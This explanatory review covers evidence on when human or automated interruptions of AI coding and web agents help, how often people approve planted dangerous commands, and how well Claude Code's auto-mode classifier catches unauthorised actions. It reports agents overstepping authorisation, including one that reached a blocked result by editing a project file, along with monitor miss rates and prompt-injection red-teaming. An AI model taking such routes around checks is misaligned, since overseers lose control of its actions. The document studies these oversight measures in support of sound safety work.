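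Under the instructions, an intervention qualified if it would make eventual success more likely than leaving the agent alone. A clumsy command did not justify one if the agent had already noticed the problem and begun to fix it. The human auditors rejected 570 of the 2,252 proposed interventions, most often because the agent could recover from the flaw, was already dealing with it, or did not yet need help when it was paused.

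The log of an uninterrupted run shows one draw of Y(0), the outcome without an interruption. Y(1), the outcome with the proposed correction, remains a guess because no agent ever received that correction. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the label a "hindsight-informed judgment rather than a measured difference". A reader who knows that a run failed may also find a fatal mistake more obvious than it was at the time. The audit covered only the proposed interventions, so it could remove false alarms from the labels but could not find moments that GPT-5.5 had wrongly allowed. A log of interruptions omits such moments for the same reason.

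*ReplayRCA* gives some evidence of how far such judgements can differ from measured effects. It treated the step that most models blamed for a failure as the correct label. GPT-6 Astra agreed with that label most often, on 87% of the runs, but ranked eighth on whether its corrections worked. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43, though part of the mismatch must be noise, since the models' repair scores were so close. In robotics, *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) tests each proposed correction instead of relying on such labels. When a model acting as coach proposes a correction, the software restores the simulator to the earlier state, carries out the correction and lets the robot continue until that stage of the task succeeds or fails.

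A monitor trained on imperfect labels can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues gave the larger version of HiSentinel to a Qwen3-Coder agent working on 50 programming tasks. The agent solved 22 of them, compared with 15 when it worked alone. Eight tasks went from failure to success and one went from success to failure. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely.

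The monitor intervened 242 times, nearly five times per task. The researchers judged each intervention only by what had happened before it, and rated 109 (45%) as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary or harmful, yet the agent still solved more tasks. Two comparison monitors did far worse. One intervened 24 times, with one beneficial intervention, and the other 284 times, with three. The second rescued one task and broke six.

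Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of the monitor that raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions. The agent solved fewer tasks with these versions (34% and 36%, against 44%). They argue that the agent can sometimes recognise a needless correction and carry on, whereas an error the monitor misses goes ahead. That is plausible, but the test was small and its results were unstable. When they changed only how the computer reused earlier calculations, which should hardly have affected the monitor's decisions, the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22. The gap between the versions is four or five tasks, so chance could explain much of it.

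### Simulating everyone else

It is harder to work out what an agent would have done when other people would have reacted to it. Waymo faced this problem with its self-driving cars, which drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel who could take over at any time. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated what would have happened without each takeover.

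The researchers gave the driving software the car's position and speed just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. Then they checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with another road user in the recording. An overlap did not prove that a collision would have happened, because the other road users had been reacting to what the operator did. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The driver behind had no need to brake, so their recorded path runs into the simulated car. In such cases the researchers replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash.

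More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, and another 18 contacts happened on the road (including driverless trips), so counting only real collisions would have missed most of the 47 events. None of them would be expected to cause severe injuries. Schwall and colleagues note that only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety, so the 99.9% figure is not a false alarm rate. Even when safety was at issue, an operator who waited until a crash was certain would be waiting too long, so a cautious person could have been right to step in even if the simulation showed no contact.

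The researchers used the software version that was on the car at the time. A newer version would have been misleading because Waymo had improved it by studying these same takeovers. Replaying an old interruption with a newer agent has the same problem. The researchers called their simulations "informative, but not definitive". Each modelled driver reacted in only one way, although real people differ in how quickly they notice a hazard, and Waymo was using its own models to assess its own cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests on closed tracks to check the simulation's assumptions, and says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready.

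In a coding session, the reactions that need modelling are usually the user's. A few seconds of driving call for one reaction, but a coding agent left to continue may ask a question or hand over its work ten minutes later, and someone has to reply. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. A language model reads the session and lists what the user wanted, what would have satisfied them, and what prompted each request. During a replay, another model compares the new agent's work with this list and writes the next message. If the recorded user complained about a premature commit, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

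Kim and colleagues tested whether the simulated users could respond sensibly to events that never took place by running each session with two kinds of agent, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them should do better, and it won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. A model judge rated the similarity of the simulated replies to the real user's at 53.2 out of 100, and at 44.9 when the simulator had to write three in a row. In just over half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested. When 16 people saw simulations of themselves, they marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them and 13% as not like them.

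These replays start from the user's opening request with a new agent. They show how a session might have gone with that agent, so they cannot establish whether the original user was right to interrupt at a particular moment. The simulated user also assumes that the real user accepted everything they did not object to, so it will accept any error the real user overlooked.

### Runs that people interrupted

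A limited search of 2026 preprints found no study that restores runs stopped by real users, leaves out the interruption and lets the same agent continue. None of the studies above does all of this. In *ReplayRCA* the supervisors are models, Zhao and colleagues judge a recorded continuation without running an alternative, and Kim and colleagues start again from the beginning. The evidence on whether people's interruptions of agents were needed therefore still rests on judgement.

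The log after an interruption is little evidence of what the agent would have done if left alone. If a user stops an agent and tells it which file contains the bug, the agent's later fix does not show whether it would have found the file on its own. Zhao and colleagues faced this problem in sessions where an agent had asked the user a question. Everything after the answer depended on it, so they used those sessions to teach the monitor when to pause but did not let it learn from what came next. Users may also have edited files or run commands outside the session, which would leave the log incomplete even before the interruption.

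The other difficulty is that software cannot always restore the world outside the agent's own files. It cannot recall an e-mail that a customer has read, or return a live website to the state it was in last March. Patel and colleagues tried to replay 215 successful runs so that they could resume them, and 37 failed in at least one attempt, even though all the runs were on standard test problems in isolated environments. Kim and colleagues accepted only sessions that a new agent could redo without outside web pages or services. A replay study of real interruptions would probably have to exclude many of the runs where the agent was about to do something irreversible to an outside system, which are also the runs where the answer matters most. Researchers could simulate the outside system, but they would again have to ask how well the simulation matched the real one.

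## How often do interruptions stop correct work, and what does that cost?

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often people interrupt an agent that is doing correct work, though a limited search could have missed such a study. The existing logs count interruptions but don't show whether the agent was wrong. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, for example, reports how often each participant stepped in, how early in the run, how many steps they took and how often the agent got control back. These figures could be the same whether a user tends to stop good runs or bad ones.

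Stopped runs can seldom be used to measure how often interruptions stop correct work, because their logs do not show how they would have ended. A user who stops an agent, looks at the files and types "carry on" may have raised a false alarm or may have stopped it only to ask a question.

Interruption rates set an upper limit on how often users stop correct work. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns. If 80% of turns were going well, users stopped at most 5.6% of those turns (4.5 ÷ 0.8), even if every interruption was a mistake. The same calculation gives a limit of about 11% for the experienced users in Anthropic's data, and under 4% at permission prompts, where users refuse 3% of requests. For whole sessions, the limit is too loose to be useful. If 45% of sessions contain an interruption, as the rough calculation in the first section suggested, false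 alarms could have affected anywhere from almost none of the good sessions to more than half of them.

Stopping an agent by mistake usually loses little work, because most turns are short. The median Claude Code turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasts about 20 seconds, and nine in ten last under a minute and a half, although one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. The larger risk is that the agent will not return to the correct approach afterwards.

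### When interrupting pays

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured that risk by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a monitor that could intervene. (The earlier example of an agent that gave up a correct answer after three objections comes from this study.) Three quantities describe the result:

- The failure rate, *p*, is the share of tasks that the agent fails when working alone.
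- The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of those failed tasks that it completes when the monitor is there.
- The disruption rate, *d*, is the share of the tasks it completes alone that it fails when the monitor is there.

Out of every 100 tasks, the monitor rescues 100 × *p* × *r* and ruins 100 × (1 − *p*) × *d*. The change in the success rate is therefore:

change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

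Intervention helps when *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*. Moving all the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*r* + *d*) > *d*, or:

*p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

The developer from the first section watched 1,000 runs, 200 of them failing, and stopped 60 bad runs and 40 good ones. If the stops rescue 30 of the bad runs and ruin 10 of the good ones, then *r* is 15% (30 of 200), *d* is 1.25% (10 of 800), and the developer adds 2 points to the success rate. The threshold failure rate is about 8%. If a better agent fails only 2% of the time and the developer's habits stay the same, the stops lower the success rate, because they rescue 3 runs in 1,000 and ruin 12.

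Vasudev and colleagues applied the rule to a pilot of 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Their agent, built on the small open model Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the tasks without the monitor. With the monitor, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the threshold was 56 ÷ 68, or 82%. The failure rate was above that, so the rule predicts a gain of about 4.5 points (0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56). The next table keeps the same *r* and *d* and varies only the failure rate.

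| Failure rate without a monitor | Rescued, per 100 tasks | Ruined, per 100 tasks | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10.7 | 6.2 | +4.5 |
| 82% | 9.8 | 10.1 | about 0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 28.0 | −22 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 44.8 | −42 |

The 22-point loss illustrates the rule but does not predict the result for any real agent, because *r* and *d* vary with the agent and the task. The pilot's estimate of *d* is also uncertain. An agent that succeeds in 11% of attempts completes about five tasks in 50, so even three repetitions would give only about 16 successes that an interruption could disrupt. Chance also inflates the estimate, because an agent that completes a task only occasionally will often fail it on a second attempt even without an interruption. Chance turns some failures into successes too. The two effects roughly cancel in the overall success rate, but they make both *r*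 and *d* look larger than they are.

The formula always holds for the runs that supplied *r* and *d*, so testing it means checking whether rates from a pilot predict results on other tasks. On all 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent alone failed 94% of the time. The pilot's rates correctly predicted a gain at that failure rate, but they overestimated its size. The predicted gain was about 8 points, and the actual gain was between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on how the monitor intervened. Vasudev and colleagues did not test whether rates measured on one kind of task apply to another, but they think they probably don't.

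The rule also treats a rescued task and a ruined one as equally important. In the second section, *W* stood for the loss that stopping a bad run prevents and *G* for the loss from stopping a good one. With those weights the threshold becomes:

*p* > (*d* × *G*) ÷ (*r* × *W* + *d* × *G*)

If the benefit of a rescue is ten times the harm of a ruined run, the pilot's threshold falls from 82% to 32%. A monitor can therefore be worth having even if it lowers the success rate, when the failures it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

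### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The monitor in these experiments was a critic, a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that Vasudev and colleagues trained to predict whether a run would fail. When it estimated the chance of failure at more than 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and told the agent that it might be heading for failure and should reconsider. The critic could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

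On tasks that were not in its training data, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This means that, given one randomly chosen example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic scores the failing example higher 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can't be used to determine where to set the cut-off or predict how the agent will react to an objection.

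The researchers tested three agents on HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 varied assistant tasks) and ALFWorld. They tried four versions of the intervention: undoing or warning, each with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted to reduce overconfidence.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Change with the best version (points) | Change with the worst version (points) |
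|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

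The large drop in MiniMax-M2.1's performance is the best-supported result. The researchers estimate that the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld, so most of the other differences could be chance. That includes Qwen's gain of 2.8 points, which was also the best of four attempts. The critic's training data included no ALFWorld runs, so its AUROC does not measure how well it predicts on that benchmark, the only one where it helped.

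Despite its high AUROC, the critic often interrupted runs on questions that Qwen could answer correctly alone. In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly. With the critic, 78 of the 100 runs received three or more interventions. Since Qwen alone got only 42 questions wrong, at least 36 of the 58 it could answer (62%) received three or more interventions. Qwen scored 57% alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions at about the critic's frequency. No cut-off between 40% and 90% restored Qwen's accuracy to 57%.

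The harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, Qwen immediately identified which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The critic objected, so Qwen began a search, and the critic objected to that too. Qwen ran out of steps without answering. The same thing happened to MiniMax-M2.1 on a large scale, raising the share of questions it left unanswered from 3.3% to 46.1%.

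Vasudev and colleagues also worked out what a perfect critic would achieve by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. The difference between that and the real critic is what disrupted runs cost:

| Agent (HotPotQA) | Alone | Real critic, undoing steps | Perfect critic | Cost of disruption (points) | Best of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 10.0 | 68.0% |
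| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 6.3 | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 29.5 | 75.0% |

The last column shows the result of running the agent twice and always keeping the better answer, which gives an idea of how much luck is involved. For Qwen, a second attempt would turn 11 of every 100 answers from wrong to right, more than the 7.7 that the critic corrected, and would presumably turn about as many from right to wrong. Luck alone could therefore explain Qwen's entire 10-point loss. For MiniMax-M2.1, luck accounts for perhaps 11 points of the 29.5, and the rest looks like real damage. The experiment cannot separate luck from damage more precisely because it has no placebo like the one in *ReplayRCA*, where false alarms were nearly harmless.

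The study's counts of recoveries and disruptions do not fit its success rates. It lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions in 323 runs of GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA, which would mean a gain of about 14 percentage points, yet no version of the critic improved that agent on either benchmark. According to the text, MiniMax-M2.1 lost 7.3 tasks for each one it recovered, but the counts show 62 lost and 61 recovered. The success rates are safer evidence, and the *r* and *d* listed for each agent are too unreliable to use in the formula.

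### When the interruption brings new information

The critic warned the agents that something might be wrong but gave them no information about the task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, every interruption gives the agent information it needs. Six models each worked on 165 web tasks, starting from a request that was incomplete, partly wrong or too restrictive. About 60% of the way through, a simulated user added the missing detail, corrected the mistake or removed the extra condition. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same agent on the original request without interruption, and they judged both runs against the final request.

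In the table, "lost" means the agent succeeded without the interruption and failed with it, and "gained" means the reverse. The captions in the study's appendix swap these labels, but only the definition in the main text fits the reported success rates.

| Model | Detail added: lost | Detail added: gained | Mistake corrected: lost | Mistake corrected: gained | Condition withdrawn: lost | Condition withdrawn: gained |
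|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 52 | 2 | 55 | 5 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 55 | 1 | 62 | 8 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 70 | 1 | 86 | 6 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 32 | 0 | 42 | 9 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5 | 35 | 1 | 41 | 7 | 29 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 27 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| All six | 20 | 271 | 5 | 311 | 45 | 181 |

Gains outnumber losses by about eleven to one. Most of the gains are unsurprising, because the uninterrupted agent was working from the wrong request and had little chance of satisfying the right one. Losses look rare because the uninterrupted agent succeeded in only 335 of the 2,970 pairs of runs, so there were few successes to lose. The interrupted agent failed in 70 of those 335 pairs, or 21%.

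Cases where the user withdraws a condition come closest to interruptions of correct work. An agent trying to meet an unnecessary condition may well find an acceptable answer anyway, and the user's message only makes the task easier. Uninterrupted agents succeeded in 203 of these cases, but interrupted agents failed in 45 of those 203 (22%). Some of these failures must be due to chance, but the researchers did not repeat the uninterrupted runs to see how often they would fail a second time.

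In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a Pittsburgh attraction. In the failed version, the agent received the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful version, it changed the field and recalculated. A person who interrupts an agent may therefore need to check that it has changed its work as well as its reply.

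When an agent succeeded both with and without an added detail, it took between 0.6 and 3.9 fewer actions on average after the interruption, depending on the model. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four tasks only when a detail was added, and it used about 22 more actions on each before failing.

### From a small critic to a person

People who interrupt an agent can usually tell it something more useful than that its run may fail. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), users gave plain-language guidance to a group of agents converting software from C to Rust. Of 29 interventions, 17 clarified the task or the way of working, for instance by explaining that success meant passing every test. Six corrected an agent that had gone off track, such as one that removed 21 tests it was supposed to update, and three settled design choices. The study did not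 test what would have happened without these messages.

Software can also give specific help. *Wink* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside a coding agent. In one example, the agent drifted from its instructions, and the monitor specified which tool and settings to use.

Specific help lowers the threshold if it rescues more runs and ruins fewer. For example, if it rescued 20% of failing runs and ruined 5% of good ones, the threshold would be 20%, compared with 82% in the ALFWorld pilot. The repair plans that Patel and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, broke no more successful runs than a restart without a plan. If *d* is in fact close to zero, intervention does more good than harm at almost any failure rate.

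However, a longer message is not enough. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic's standard warning with one that the agent's own model wrote to fit the situation. With the new warnings, Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it reached without the critic, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The new warnings drew only on what the agent had already seen, so they gave it no new information.

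People also interrupt far less often than the critic did. Apart from chance, a monitor can ruin a good run only by interrupting it, so *d* cannot be higher than the share of good runs that the monitor interrupts. For the critic, that share was at least 62% in one round. People interrupt about one turn in 20, which probably keeps *d* much lower on short tasks, but the chance of at least one mistaken interruption grows with the length of the run.

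However, a user's mistaken instruction may do more damage than a vague warning, because it gives the agent a definite wrong direction to follow. After a vague warning, the agent can keep its answer, as Qwen sometimes did. None of these experiments tested the effect of mistaken instructions. Interruptions also take people's time. In the software conversion study, each intervention took the user about five minutes, many times longer than a typical Claude Code turn. When a person stops correct work by mistake and the agent recovers, the main loss is probably the person's time.

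## How often do people let a harmful action go ahead?

Misses are easier to measure than false alarms, because researchers can plant a harmful action and record who stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers and published the results in August 2026. A week later, auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, became the default on several Claude Code plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide.

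### The planted commands

The testers were professionals Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, on code that was not their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

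The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6. Subtraction gives the other two cells in this table, 137 commands stopped by both and 110 stopped by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
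| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, sampling error is small, and the true rate for people like them in this setting is probably between 12% and 16%. The table also shows that a person would have added little to the classifier, since the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

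Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. They may have stopped reading or become less willing to object. The drop could also be partly due to differences between testers, because those who approve everything immediately get through more prompts. The testers who reached 50 may therefore have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to plant the command, or how many testers were in each group.

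The largest gap in the results is that they don't include a false-alarm rate for the testers. A person who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have the same score. The testers probably weren't refusing at random, since Claude Code users refuse only 3% of prompts in everyday work. If the testers refused harmless commands about that often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, so some of them did notice something. But the 3% comes from different people doing different work. A later section uses both rates to calculate sensitivity (d′), which requires assuming that the 3% applies to the testers.

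The testers may have caught fewer dangerous commands than developers would on their own projects. They had nothing to lose, and some may have reasoned that deleting files in somebody else's test environment could do little harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic was also justifying a product decision. It does not list the "clearly dangerous" commands, but since each one replaced another command, it probably had little to do with what the user asked for, and the classifier is built to detect that kind of mismatch. These factors probably don't explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but they make 14% a poor estimate of what a developer would catch while working on a live database.

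### What people approve in ordinary use

Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier engineering post on auto mode, which came out by early April 2026. Anthropic does not explain why the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have asked to do fewer bad things, or the mix of commands that still produce a prompt may have changed.

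The 97% leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. People who have turned off the prompts cannot use them to refuse a dangerous command, so the testers' 13.6% applies only when someone is still answering prompts.

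The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they have read something and have a view about it. Plans are written in ordinary language, and there are far fewer of them. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants something different, so the 39% rate doesn't measure how well people detect errors in plans.

Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. The study warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue and should not be read as growing trust. This warning applies to tools that treat past approvals as evidence of what the user wants.

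In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did so more often than those who did not. This may mean that knowing about the danger doesn't make people check more, or only that heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports, and an action approved without close review is not necessarily harmful.

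### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

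Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag as well as on how many go wrong. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 sessions were seriously harmful, in both manual and auto mode. If the systems flagged 79 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 208 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each kind of session, so the true difference in safety could be smaller or larger than the published figures suggest.

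Users also chose their own mode, possibly influenced by Anthropic's advice to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). If users follow that advice, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause production-level harm, so more such harm would occur there even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random, or at least match sessions by the kind of system the agent could reach.

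The grading adds some uncertainty because a model assessed both how bad the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor any check of the grades against human judgement. The result fits the tester experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The comparison with people depends on the figures for the classifier, which vary greatly from test to test. According to Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode lets the agent read any file and edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review and undo the edits later. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, then re-examines any flagged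 action in a slower step that reasons about it.

The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second step cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. Even at that rate, most blocks can be false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about 0.8 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones per 1,000, so about 17% of blocked actions would be dangerous. A false alarm does little harm here because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

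The 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

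Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The tester experiment suggests that such people are uncommon, but it did not test for them or measure how well they would do.

Outside organisations ran some of the later tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the company acted on the findings. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that the work took place but gives no rates. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other content could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded against the same models with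 permission checks off, so the test could show almost nothing about how much protection the classifier added.

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose exact scope was not, such as clearing out old code branches, cancelling stale jobs on a shared computer, restarting faulty services or deleting old stored files. For each request, they listed in advance the items the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a model compared each one with the list.

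Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones (19.8%). Much of the problem came from file edits, which the classifier never checks. They made up 93 of the actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. For example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job from a file in the project folder.

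The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%), so it hardly distinguished between them on these requests. It blocked more of both kinds when the request concerned a production system. The 32% false-alarm rate is probably somewhat too high, because agents sometimes retried a blocked command one item at a time and each retry counted again. Auto mode only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%.

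| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Anthropic, commands planted for testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
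| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |

Ji and colleagues do not think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and more than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised, which would be very unusual in ordinary work. Their agents also edited files partly because the usual command-line tools were hard to find in the simulated environment, and such edits do damage only where the files control a real system. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's code and where it is going. The difference still matters for the tester experiment, because the classifier is good at stopping plainly dangerous commands but much worse at deciding whether the user meant this job or the one next to it. Nobody has measured how often people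 miss that second kind of mistake, so a person who knows whose job it is might do better than the classifier there.

Some commands can't be judged from their text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a project. A file in the project defines what "clean" means, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The researchers tested six existing approval systems, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, on tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 35% to 94% of these tasks, depending on the system, and in 15% to 21% of a second set of tasks with a wider range of dangers.

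Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a container, records what it does, and undoes it if a model judges that the effects go beyond the request. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden dangers and 6.7% of the others. It blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Each system did each task once, and Caper's developers ran the comparison. But the improvement is easy to explain, because Caper uses information about a command's effects that the command's text does not contain.

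A person at a permission prompt usually lacks that information too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do, for instance because it showed only the name of a script. Some reports fall into both groups. All the reports describe problems, so they can't show how often people approve harmful commands. They do suggest that people approve some harmful commands because the prompt is unclear, and that a more attentive user would have approved them too.

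### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

The people in Anthropic's experiment each judged one command, while Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, asked people to follow whole tasks. They built 16 websites modelled on shops, social media and video services. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

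Twenty-two people each did eight of the tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They watched recordings of Operator at work and could pause them. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation. The table shows how often they avoided the trick on the tasks with the largest differences or the lowest scores.

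| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an account that is not required | 40% | 25% |
| Disguises important information | 20% | 33% |
| Pressures the user to disclose data | 25% | 50% |
| Leaves a harmful option already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Words a consent question confusingly | 46% | 82% |
| Adds or conceals something until late in the purchase | 70% | 100% |
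| Average of all 16 tasks | 72% | 85% |

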